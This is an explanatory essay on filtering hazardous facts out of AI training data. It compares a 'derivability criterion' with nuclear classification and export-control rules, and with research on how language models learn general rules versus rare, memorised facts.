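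The improvement can't be credited just to knowing that SDPO works, because the newer models also knew how it works and may have been better at research. Even the older models had a faint hint, since a request to beat a baseline suggests that somebody thinks it's possible.

In a further experiment, Epoch AI removed the difference between models by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper, but Fable 5 still fell short of the original result. The paper includes both the method and the news that SDPO worked, so the news alone would probably not have let Fable 5 match that result either. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck. To measure the value of existence information directly, researchers would have to tell a model only that somebody had gained a stated number of points, and compare its results with the same model's results without any help.

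### Can a filter remove the news?

It is a contingent fact that somebody has done something, and often a model could not work it out from the laws of nature. Under the derivability criterion, a developer should delete such a fact if it is hazardous. But a filter that looks for exact values, sequences and procedures will usually miss it, because a statement like "Researchers have succeeded" contains none of these. The statement may appear in a headline, an encyclopedia summary or a parliamentary speech.

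Texts with the least technical detail may even spread the hazard furthest. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses the news coverage of a team that assembled horsepox, a virus, from synthetic DNA. People familiar with synthetic biology already knew that such work was possible, but the news articles connected the earlier, harmless achievements with dangerous viruses for other readers, most of whom would not have made the connection themselves.

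Some secrecy rules protect even the "fact of" a programme, but a training corpus contains both reports of an achievement and evidence of its consequences. If a developer deleted every report, the corpus might still include the regulations and public warnings that followed. A model could infer from these that something had worked, much as Japan did from the Geneva protocols. Deleting them too would remove a good deal of ordinary history and politics.

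Existence information also makes it unsafe to judge hazardous facts one at a time. A reviewer might decide that a model could not rederive a missing method because testing 1,024 approaches would be too expensive. But if a news story elsewhere in the corpus narrows these to 32, testing them may fit within the model's budget. Even if the developer deletes that story, a user who has read it can put the relevant sentence in a prompt.

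## Where do secrecy and export rules draw the line?

Since the 1940s, officials who classify nuclear research have had to decide which scientific information to withhold, knowing that readers would combine anything released with whatever else they knew. In 1946, the physicist Louis Ridenour told a United States Senate committee that there are two kinds of secret. The senators had no way to find out a number he had thought of and kept to himself, but if he kept a physical measurement secret, they could still make it themselves.

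A classification handbook on the Federation of American Scientists website builds on this example by distinguishing subjective secrets from objective ones. Subjective secrets are arbitrary decisions, such as the date of an invasion, which an adversary can learn only through a leak or theft. Objective secrets include facts of nature, which competent scientists anywhere can discover with the right equipment. The handbook also counts technical methods as objective, although a method is not a fact of nature and several methods would usually do the same job.

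The derivability criterion would have a developer delete subjective secrets, such as the padlock code, and leave objective ones in the training data. Governments classify both kinds, because rediscovering an objective secret takes time. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1945 that other nations could eventually solve the same problems and that it was "merely a case of relative speed". Trade secret law departs further from the criterion by protecting only objective secrets. It lets a company sue over a stolen recipe that a rival might have worked out alone, but it doesn't cover a product's launch date. One reason is that a recipe costs money to develop, so a court can put a price on the theft.

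The handbook also observes that subjective secrets tend to be compact and easy for anyone to understand, which makes them easy to pass on, while scientific secrets usually fill long reports that only other scientists can follow. Even if a model can't derive a missing code, a user who has it can type it into a prompt in seconds. Restoring a missing branch of science would take far more text, and perhaps further training. This complicates the criterion, because the facts a model is least able to derive may also be the easiest to supply from outside.

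### Presumptions and criteria in the nuclear rule

The current American rule on nuclear secrets dates largely from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which updated an older version. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out what to classify in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. RD stands for Restricted Data, a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and about the production and use of the nuclear material that goes into them. FRD and TFNI are related categories. Information counts as Restricted Data only if its unauthorised release would also pose an undue risk to national security.

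When new information comes up, the director of the department's Office of Classification first checks that nobody wants it classified for a forbidden reason, such as hiding a mistake. The director then consults two lists. One contains subjects presumed unclassified, including basic science (from mathematics to medicine) and general descriptions of how production processes work. The other contains subjects presumed classified, including detailed weapon designs and details of the critical steps in production. Someone who follows the derivability criterion would want to divide a corpus in roughly the same way.

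The presumptions hold "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", and anyone who wants to depart from them has to argue for it. Under an earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), officials had to presume that basic science was unclassified unless the criteria indicated otherwise.

Four of the seven criteria concern harm: whether publication would expose American weapons to countermeasures, significantly help potential adversaries develop a nuclear capability, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. Two concern benefits to public welfare (including education and economic growth) and to the running of government programmes. The last is how apparent the information already is to knowledgeable people. The rule has no formula for combining the criteria, but if there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, the director cannot classify it.

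### The same physics on both sides of the line

None of the criteria depends on whether the information is a law of nature. Officials presume that most physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are unclassified. They presume that the properties of materials under the conditions nuclear explosions produce are classified if that information is "principally useful only" for designing and analysing weapons.

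The two sets of properties are equally lawlike, just as water's boiling point is equally lawlike at sea level, where it is 100 °C, and on the summit of Everest, where it is about 70 °C. If a government published the sea-level figure and classified the summit figure, the reason would have to be that only certain people needed the summit figure. The nuclear rule likewise separates ordinary conditions from extreme ones according to who would use the information and for what.

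Contingent facts can also be either classified or unclassified. Officials presume that the date and place of an American nuclear test are unclassified but that the deployment of specific weapons is classified, although nobody could derive either from physics. A reviewer who sorted documents into laws and contingent facts would therefore get any of the four cases right only by luck.

Sometimes the rule allows officials to release a range but not the exact value. For instance, they can presume that a test's yield range, such as "less than 20 kilotons", is open without releasing the exact yield. A developer could similarly replace a hazardous number with a range instead of deleting the page, so that the text keeps its general meaning.

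Several of the rule's presumptions of openness cover what officials call the "fact of" something, such as the fact that weapons have certain safety features, that a test took place, or that a material is present at a named site. The rule treats much of this information about existence as harmless, but these presumptions don't cover the technical details. A 1997 review for the Department of Energy held that officials must closely guard information "confirming the technical merits of various approaches" to weapon development. Officials can therefore disclose that an event happened but keep secret which approach worked, since knowing that would shorten someone else's search.

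Even a bare fact can reveal more when readers know where it came from. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist and senior reviewer, described this problem in a 1950 article. A paper on some material may seem motivated by ordinary curiosity until readers learn that it came from a weapons laboratory. Manley also gave the opposing view, that a rival can recognise useful information whatever its origin.

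### A derivability test with a stated budget

The criterion closest to derivability is whether information is so widely known or "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the whole system less credible. Whether information is readily apparent depends on the observer, as does whether it can be derived.

The test is loose, however, because it doesn't specify what the observers know, how long they may think or what equipment they have. It is also only one of seven considerations, so if publishing a fact would do enough harm, officials may classify it even though experts could readily work it out.

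Officials had used a much more exact test in 1945. They were preparing the official history of the Manhattan Project that appeared days after the atomic bombings, which people usually call the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, they thought that releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the rest secret. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for choosing it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives the wording from an army history that quotes a letter Groves sent to Smyth on 21 May 1945. The rules contain three pairs of tests:

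1. The information is important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, *or* it is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally know it already, *or* they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge together with the knowledge that the project had succeeded overall.
3. It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, *or* a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

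The rules separately excluded information about the actual construction of a bomb.

So the rules allowed information that competent scientists could deduce or that a small team could rediscover with modest means. They also specified nearly everything that a definition of "derivable in practice" needs, including the people, the time, the equipment and the starting knowledge, which included the news that the project had worked.

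How strict the rules were depends on how the three pairs of tests combine. Quist says an item had to pass one test in each pair. But the quoted text has "or" between the second and third pairs, which suggests that an item that passed the first pair needed to pass only one of the other two pairs. If that is right, Smyth would have withheld such an item only if it bore on bomb production and outsiders could neither deduce it nor easily rediscover it. That is very close to the derivability criterion, which removes facts that are both hazardous and underivable.

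On Quist's reading, by contrast, Smyth would have had to leave out harmless facts that outsiders didn't know and couldn't deduce, such as who had organised a particular laboratory. The report was partly an administrative history, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one without such facts. The "or" reading therefore seems more likely to describe what Smyth did, though we can't be sure from the wording alone.

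People who knew the project disagreed about how much the published report gave away. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists working on it, estimated the report would save a foreign government no more than three months. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called its release a serious breach of security. Quist thinks it was probably the most significant release of atomic information for countries that wanted a bomb.

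A test for single facts can miss the value of a collection. Suppose a report contains 40 unrelated results, each of which would take a team of 15 people a year to rediscover. Every result passes the college-laboratory test, but rediscovering all of them would take 600 person-years. A developer who set a reasoner a budget for each missing fact would have the same problem, so one budget should cover everything the reasoner would have to rederive for a given project.

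The people who wrote the rules also assumed they could judge what outsiders would deduce. According to a reader's letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar and sonar, but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report. They turned their notes into a book and submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the physicists agreed to drop a discussion of one highly sensitive subject. The letter doesn't say how accurate that discussion was, but it suggests that expert readers could get beyond the published text quickly enough to worry the authorities.

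After the war, Tolman chaired a committee that wrote the first general policy on releasing the project's secrets. The committee listed three reasons to withhold information and eight reasons to release it, including that it was "readily obtainable by theory or minor experimentation". It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided against it. It expected the importance of each reason to change as general knowledge advanced.

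In August 1946 the senior reviewers, including Manley, told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". Officials largely came to act on that view for basic science. The department later estimated that it and its predecessors had declassified all basic science related to atomic energy by 1953, but only about half of the information on weapon technology by 1993.

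### Teaching, publication and performance

Export rules cover information as well as goods. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the American rules for military exports. Their definition of technical data (Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical data*, 2022) covers information needed to design, make, operate or repair a military item, such as blueprints and instructions. It excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", information in the public domain, and general descriptions of military systems.

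Whether something is commonly taught depends on what courses include, not on whether it is a law or can be derived. Every biology student learns the genetic code, although chemistry alone would probably not be enough to rederive it. An engineer might derive a useful formula in ten minutes, but the exclusion for commonly taught material wouldn't cover it if no course had included it. The boundary also shifts whenever universities change what they teach.

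The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deal mainly with dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. They don't apply to the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. The regulations define fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. They also exempt published information and what a university teaches in the courses listed in its catalogue.

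Suppose a university team and a company both measure how much heat the same alloy can withstand. The university team plans to publish its figure and hasn't agreed to any restrictions, so the export rules don't cover it. The company keeps its figure as a commercial secret, and may need a licence to send it abroad if the alloy is on the control list. The two figures are identical and equally hard to derive, so the export rules apply differently only because of the circumstances of the research.

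The EAR's controls on technology depend on the word "required", which covers only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. The regulations give the example of an imaginary product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Production techniques A, B and C can together reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes the product to 400. Only D and E count as "required", even though a manufacturer uses all five.

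This test measures what a piece of information adds to a baseline. It would let a developer keep knowledge that serves many harmless purposes and remove only the part that takes somebody over a dangerous threshold. But the result changes with the baseline. If engineers improve A until it reaches 400 megahertz without D or E, controlling D and E no longer protects anything. The test also needs an agreed threshold. Export officials have a published list of products and performance levels, while a developer would have to decide what level of ability is dangerous, then work out which texts contribute to it.

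The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology, exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. It also exempts technology in the public domain and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

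| Rule | Question for the reviewer | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear presumptions | Is the subject on the open list or the classified list? | Mostly the text itself |
| Smyth Report | Could competent outsiders deduce it, or a small college laboratory find it in a year? | The judgement of experts |
| ITAR exclusion | Do schools and universities commonly teach the principle? | Courses and textbooks |
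| EAR, fundamental research | Did the researchers intend to publish, and accept no restrictions? | The history of the project |
| EAR, "required" | Does it take a product to the controlled level of performance? | Knowledge of what other methods achieve |
| Wassenaar exemption | Was the work mainly a search for basic principles? | The researchers' aims |

Only the Smyth rules directly test whether information can be derived. A filter could approximate the subject test by scoring a document's topic, and perhaps the teaching test by checking how many textbooks cover the same principle. The tests of intention would be much harder to approximate, because a web page containing a measurement seldom includes the reason somebody made it. Intention is also the wrong thing to test, because a hazardous result is no safer in a training corpus if its discoverers were merely curious.

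The exemptions for published information can't carry over to filtering training data at all. Export officials try to keep information from spreading, so there is little point in controlling what anyone can already read. Classification rules follow the same reasoning. According to FAS, one step in deciding whether to classify national security information was to determine whether the government controlled it. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999) barred officials from classifying information in the public domain. But a pretraining corpus is largely public text, so a developer who exempted everything public would have almost nothing left to filter.

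A filter, by contrast, leaves the hazardous page online and is meant only to prevent a model from learning it and explaining it to people who would not otherwise have found or understood it. Officials sometimes have a similar aim when they keep protecting a secret that has leaked, hoping that fewer people will notice it or trust it. The 1997 review of nuclear secrets held that an unauthorised disclosure does not necessarily justify declassification.

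### What a developer could copy

The nuclear rule's order of decisions would suit a training-data filter. A developer could first presume that some subjects are safe and others hazardous, then let reviewers make exceptions in either direction. For padlocks, the developer might presume that the physics of levers is safe and that instructions for opening a specific padlock model are hazardous. A reviewer could then restore a page about a padlock model that no longer exists, or remove a physics page that describes a weakness in a current model.

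The exceptions depend on good reviewers, though. When declassification began in 1946, the army blocked anything that its guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists objected. Manley wrote to the officer in charge that a guide could be a "body of law" that covered every possible point and that people could apply without any scientific background, or it could help competent people use their judgement consistently. The army accepted that judgement was essential. A developer who wants the same flexibility has to get it from an automatic classifier, because a training corpus is far too large for people to read.

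Declassification reviewers have sometimes read too fast. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission began a review of old files that eventually covered about 2.8 million documents. It required only one review per document instead of the usual two, and experts sometimes judged papers outside their fields. During a 33-day session at Los Alamos in 1973, about 25 people went through 388,092 documents. That is about 470 documents per person per day, or roughly one a minute in an eight-hour day. At that pace, one person would need more than two million days to review a corpus of a billion documents.

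The Department of Energy later estimated that 1% to 3% of the 1.46 million documents released in this programme, or about 15,000 to 44,000, should have stayed classified. A sample from Los Alamos had an error rate of about 6%. In 1978 somebody without a security clearance found one of the wrongly released documents on the open shelves of the laboratory's library. It reportedly contained significant weapon design information.

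Quist's explanation of such errors also applies to filters. A document about one subject often contains a stray passage about another, and a reviewer who knows only the main subject may not recognise it. Sometimes the secret is never stated but can be inferred from a subtle association that only a real expert would notice. A filter that scores whole documents by topic would be likely to miss both. Filtering smaller pieces of text, as Rathi and Radford do, could catch the stray passage, but not a secret that a reader has to infer from several harmless-looking sentences.

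The nuclear rule also gives people ways to object. Anyone may propose that the department declassify something. A person with access to the information can challenge its classification, should get an initial response within 60 days, and can appeal if the agency hasn't responded within 180 days. Agencies must protect employees who bring challenges from retribution. The ban on certain reasons for classifying also guards against improper secrecy, and officials have needed such limits. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials ordered that records of human radiation experiments stay classified, citing public relations and possible lawsuits.

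A developer could adopt such a ban to prevent anyone from using a safety filter to remove a competitor's work or criticism of the company. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, since developers publish few precise details of what they remove. But a public list of every document a filter removed would help people find hazardous material. Manley noted a similar problem with secrecy rules: nobody can define exactly which information is secret without revealing some of it. Tolman's committee dealt with this by giving each reviewer only the part of the guide they needed. A developer could similarly publish its broad categories and let independent auditors see the full list in confidence.

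Regular declassification would be easier for AI developers to copy. As reasoners improve, they can derive more of what a filter removed, so removing it achieves less, and a developer can restore the text the next time it trains a model. Releasing something by mistake is harder to correct than withholding it by mistake. In 1979 the Department of Energy could order its staff to protect the wrongly released documents again, but it could not take back what people had already read. Similarly, a developer that finds a hazardous document in the training data of an open-weight model can remove it from the next model, but people will still have copies of the old one.

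## Why do language models learn rules sooner than rare facts?

How much a missed document matters depends on how often a model must see a statement to learn it. Training text contains many examples of a general rule. "Jumped", "walked" and "opened" all form the English past tense in the same way, so a model that has never seen "padlocked" can still produce it. But a model can learn the year a particular village school opened only from pages that state it, unless something else in the corpus reveals the date.

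### How examples add up

Each training example has a gradient, which measures how the model's error on that example changes with each weight. The training software averages the gradients over a batch of examples and uses the average to adjust the weights. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) proposed that this averaging explains which patterns a network learns. Gradients from different examples reinforce each other when they point the same way, but not when they are unrelated.

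Suppose a batch contains 1,000 sentences, and each sentence's gradient has two parts of equal length. One part comes from a rule that all the sentences share, and the other from a fact that only that sentence states. When the gradients are averaged, the shared part keeps its full length, while the part from each fact shrinks to a thousandth of its length. The weights therefore move a thousand times as far towards the rule as towards any single fact.

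*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses the same idea to explain rote learning. If the examples have no pattern in common, training fits them case by case, and what the network learns helps little with new cases. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this account holds only at the very beginning of training, when the network gets most examples wrong. Once the network handles the ordinary examples, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the overall gradient. Presumably, a network can learn isolated facts because the examples that follow a rule have little effect on the gradient once it has learned the rule.

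How soon a language model learns something depends more on how often it is repeated than on whether it follows a rule. "Went" breaks the past-tense rule, and the name of France's capital follows from no rule, but both are so common that any language model learns them. A general principle that appears in only three obscure papers gets as little reinforcement as the date of the village school. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) derives a similar order from a mathematical model of text, in which a language model first learns frequent patterns of syntax and then learns facts, from most to least frequent.

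### A plateau before the first facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) documents this in small models trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and none could be derived from the others. The researchers tested each model on wordings it had not seen for a given person, so reciting a training sentence would not help.

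The researchers compared each model with a baseline that gave the best possible predictions based on how common each answer was, without any information about individuals. If 200 birthplaces were equally common, for instance, the baseline would give each a probability of 1 in 200. The models reached this level very quickly by learning what sort of word follows "was born in". They then stopped improving for a long time before they began to connect particular people with particular answers. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, so doubling the population, which halves how often each person appears, roughly doubled it.

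During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model must give the answer. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by copying these patterns from a trained model into a new one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. So facts seem slow to learn partly because a model must first build general machinery for recalling them. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because frequently mentioned people help a model build this machinery sooner, although facts about the rarest people then took longer to learn. Filtering out hazardous facts won't keep a model on the plateau, because the harmless facts in a web-sized corpus are more than enough to get it past that stage.

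*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that as the dataset grows, models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. This seems to conflict with models learning rules before rare facts, but it compares datasets of different sizes, not stages of training. A model can store a small dataset outright, and needs shared patterns only when there is more data than it can hold. Pretraining corpora are far larger than that.

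### Rules and facts in one learner

A network that has learned the rule still has to find room for the exceptions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, describe a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example consists of *d* random numbers, written **x**, and a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1. A fraction 1 − *ε* of the labels follow a hidden rule:

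*y* = sign(**w**\* · **x** / √*d*).

The rule multiplies each number by a fixed hidden weight, adds up the results, and labels the example by whether the total is positive or negative. A coin toss decides the label for the remaining fraction *ε* of examples, which are the "facts".

The learner sees all the examples and then faces two tests:

- The generalization error is the fraction of new inputs on which the learner's answer differs from the rule's.
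- The memorization error is the fraction of coin-toss examples from the training data for which the learner fails to return the label it was shown.

The data don't show which labels are facts. A coin toss agrees with the rule half the time, so if coin tosses set 20% of the labels (*ε* = 0.2), 10% of all labels contradict the rule. To the learner, the data look exactly like the output of a rule with 10% of its labels misprinted. Only the examiner, who kept a record of the coin tosses, can tell whether a label that contradicts the rule is a fact to remember or an error to ignore.

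This ambiguity matters because of regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages a learner from fitting every detail. Regularization is a standard defence against misprints, but a strong penalty also prevents the learner from fitting rare facts. With almost no penalty, a learner with enough capacity fits every label, including random ones.

The simplest learner has one weight for each input number and cannot do well on both tests. If it found the hidden rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because the coin tosses have nothing to do with the rule. More flexible learners can do both. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which behave like very wide networks whose internal features are fixed in advance. Two quantities describe such a learner: *μ*₁, the strength of the component that follows the rule, and *μ*⋆, the strength of the components left over for storing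 exceptions. When the learner minimises squared error, the best balance is

*μ*⋆² / *μ*₁² = π / (2(1 − *ε*)²) − 1.

This ratio is about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 1.45 when a fifth are. At the right ratio, the learner recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as any learner of this type can. If *μ*⋆ is smaller, the learner needs some regularization to learn the rule as well as possible, and it then recalls fewer facts. If *μ*⋆ is larger, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. Memorizing facts can add little error on new inputs. With *ε* at 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input number, the best of these learners err on 20.8% of new inputs, compared with a theoretical minimum of 20.1%.

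The team also tried real images, where networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorize random labels on pictures of cars. In a network with fixed random features, the version that best told cats from dogs failed to recall many car labels. A four-layer network that learned its own features recalled every car label, even at the setting where it best told cats from dogs.

These results describe a learner after training, so they don't show which part it learned first. They do give the derivability criterion some support. If arbitrary facts act like errors in the examples of a rule, deleting them should make the rule no harder to learn, and perhaps easier. The support is limited because the facts in this model are unrelated to the rule by design. In real text, a page that gives an exact measurement usually also explains the science behind it, so deleting the page also removes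 a few examples of the rule.

### Early estimates of what a model can hold

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), the first large study of rare facts in language models, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. One model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

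Questions with few matching documents might just be harder, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the matching documents (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many matching documents. There was little difference on questions with few, because the full-corpus model rarely answered those correctly either.

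Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how much a model could store if it saw every fact often enough. They trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits the models must have held to answer as accurately as they did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated is more than everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. In the biographies, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.0 bits. One of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, one of 300 universities 8.2, one of 100 subjects 6.6 and one of 263 employers 8.0. The work city adds none because it follows from the employer. At about 46.6 bits per person,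 the model could hold the biographies of roughly 300 million people, not counting their names. With 100 exposures per fact, it could hold 150 million. Morris and colleagues later used a different method and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the same model about 25 billion bits.

A developer can't rely on a model lacking the capacity to store a hazardous value, since a padlock code needs only 16 bits. Storage is limited more by how often the model sees the value and by the quality of the surrounding text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. Putting a marker such as a website's name before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the models learned which sources were worth storing. A model may therefore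 learn a hazardous fact more readily from a reliable reference site than from spam.

### How recall depends on size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 references that came back, and the team scored each for accuracy and relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. For 16 models of known size with a conventional design, the scores fitted

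quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Putting some round numbers into the formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
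| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Small models often produced the format of a reference without the correct content. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book listed with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics. Larger models recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

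The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, of which size alone accounts for 42%. Models of the same size but different training could differ by up to 0.23. Smith and colleagues tested only English-language references with a single prompt, and they used counts of published works because they could not see the training data. They also did not vary frequency themselves, so they can't establish that it caused the differences. One author co-founded the checking service, but the other four carried out its human validation.

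Extrapolating to larger models is riskier still. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model they tested, to score 0.90 on the rural dropout topic. Using the rounded coefficients above lowers that estimate to about 33 trillion.

The formula has no term for when a model was built, and it may not need one for facts of this kind. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, leaving out any that a rule could answer. Across 93 open-weight models, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, although models have become much better at reasoning for their size. If this holds, better training methods will let a small model derive more but not remember more. That favours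 filtering out facts that no reasoning could supply, at least while models stay the same size.

### Why larger models keep rare material

A larger model could learn more because it has more room, but training on a mixture of material gives another reason why size could help. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied simplified networks that had to learn many tasks at once, each with several features. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within the task.

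Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and within each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's features have utilities (importance times the task's share of the data) of 0.95, 0.24, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's features, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

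Interference makes the competition harder for small networks. Each time a rare example appears, the weights shift slightly towards it. A small network still makes errors on common tasks, and the updates that correct them overwrite this shift before the next rare example arrives. A large network has learned the common tasks well, so their gradients are weak and the shift survives. Huang and colleagues showed this by withholding a rare task for a while and then supplying all the missed examples at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. Long gaps harmed learning of the rare task far more in narrow networks than in wide ones.

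Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when the tasks were rare. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the direction of change that the rare task needed, but in a model with a billion parameters they hardly affected it. They did not test the largest models, and they consider interference one of several possible explanations.

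The invented tasks were rules, since the models had to give correct answers for pairs of tokens they had never seen together. Facts show a similar pattern. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same Wikipedia text and estimated how often the text stated each fact. A Llama model with 360 million parameters was more accurate than one with 208 million on facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times (32.7% against 29.1%), but slightly less accurate on more frequent facts (85.4% against 88.7%).

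### What happens with facts seen once

The rarest facts, which appear in a single document, set a minimum on how often some models make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which can't be determined from the rest of the training data. They contrast these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules. The derivability criterion needs a similar distinction.

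Their argument starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If half the birds on a birdwatcher's list belong to species seen only once, the next bird has a roughly even chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if a corpus contains a million posts, each reporting what somebody had for lunch, and half of these lunches appear in no other post, about half of all future lunch reports will be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, must therefore give about half its probability to lunches it has never seen, and nearly all the plausible lunches in that group did not happen.

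For *n* training documents, Kalai and Vempala show that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*, *F* is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. In the lunch example, *M* is 0.5 and the last term is 0.007. If *H* is much larger than *F*, the third term is negligible, so a perfectly calibrated model invents at least 49% of the lunches it reports.

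The bound applies to text that a model generates without a prompt, and a model may still recall a fact it saw once. Developers can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) did this by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, which reduced the rate of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the result to answers to prompts and allows for a model that replies "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of the original assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out.

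If developers delete every document that states an arbitrary fact, the model never sees that fact in training. A calibrated model asked for a random padlock code would then spread its probability over all 64,000 possibilities, and would usually give a plausible but wrong code. Zucchet and colleagues saw the beginnings of this behaviour in their small models, which started giving overconfident answers about people absent from the training data just as they began to learn about the people in it. Evaluators therefore have to check a filtered model's answers for accuracy, because a fluent answer is not evidence that the model learned the fact.

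The proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for lunches but not for science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that discoveries fall between the arbitrary and the systematic, because existing data make some unseen candidates more plausible than others without settling which are true. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with stated properties, then checked the proposals against materials published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with a higher share of once-seen facts consistently made more correct proposals. Rare facts may therefore be more useful to a model than one would expect from their number, and a developer who deleted them throughout a subject could weaken the model's ability to make useful guesses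 there.

### Deleting the fact and missing a copy

A model learns a rare fact from a handful of documents. If a filter removes all of them, the model can learn the fact only from whatever clues remain elsewhere. A common rule is much harder to remove, because a filter that deleted nine-tenths of its examples might still leave millions. To this extent, the way models learn suits the derivability criterion.

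But how often a statement appears in training data is not a reliable sign of whether it is a law or a contingent fact. The date of a famous battle is contingent, yet a filter would have to find it in a vast number of pages. A general principle from a small branch of chemistry may appear in so few pages that deleting them keeps a model from learning it directly. To predict what a filter will remove, a developer would have to count how many documents state each fact or principle, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Even that count is rough. When they checked a sample of their matched documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question they were matched to.

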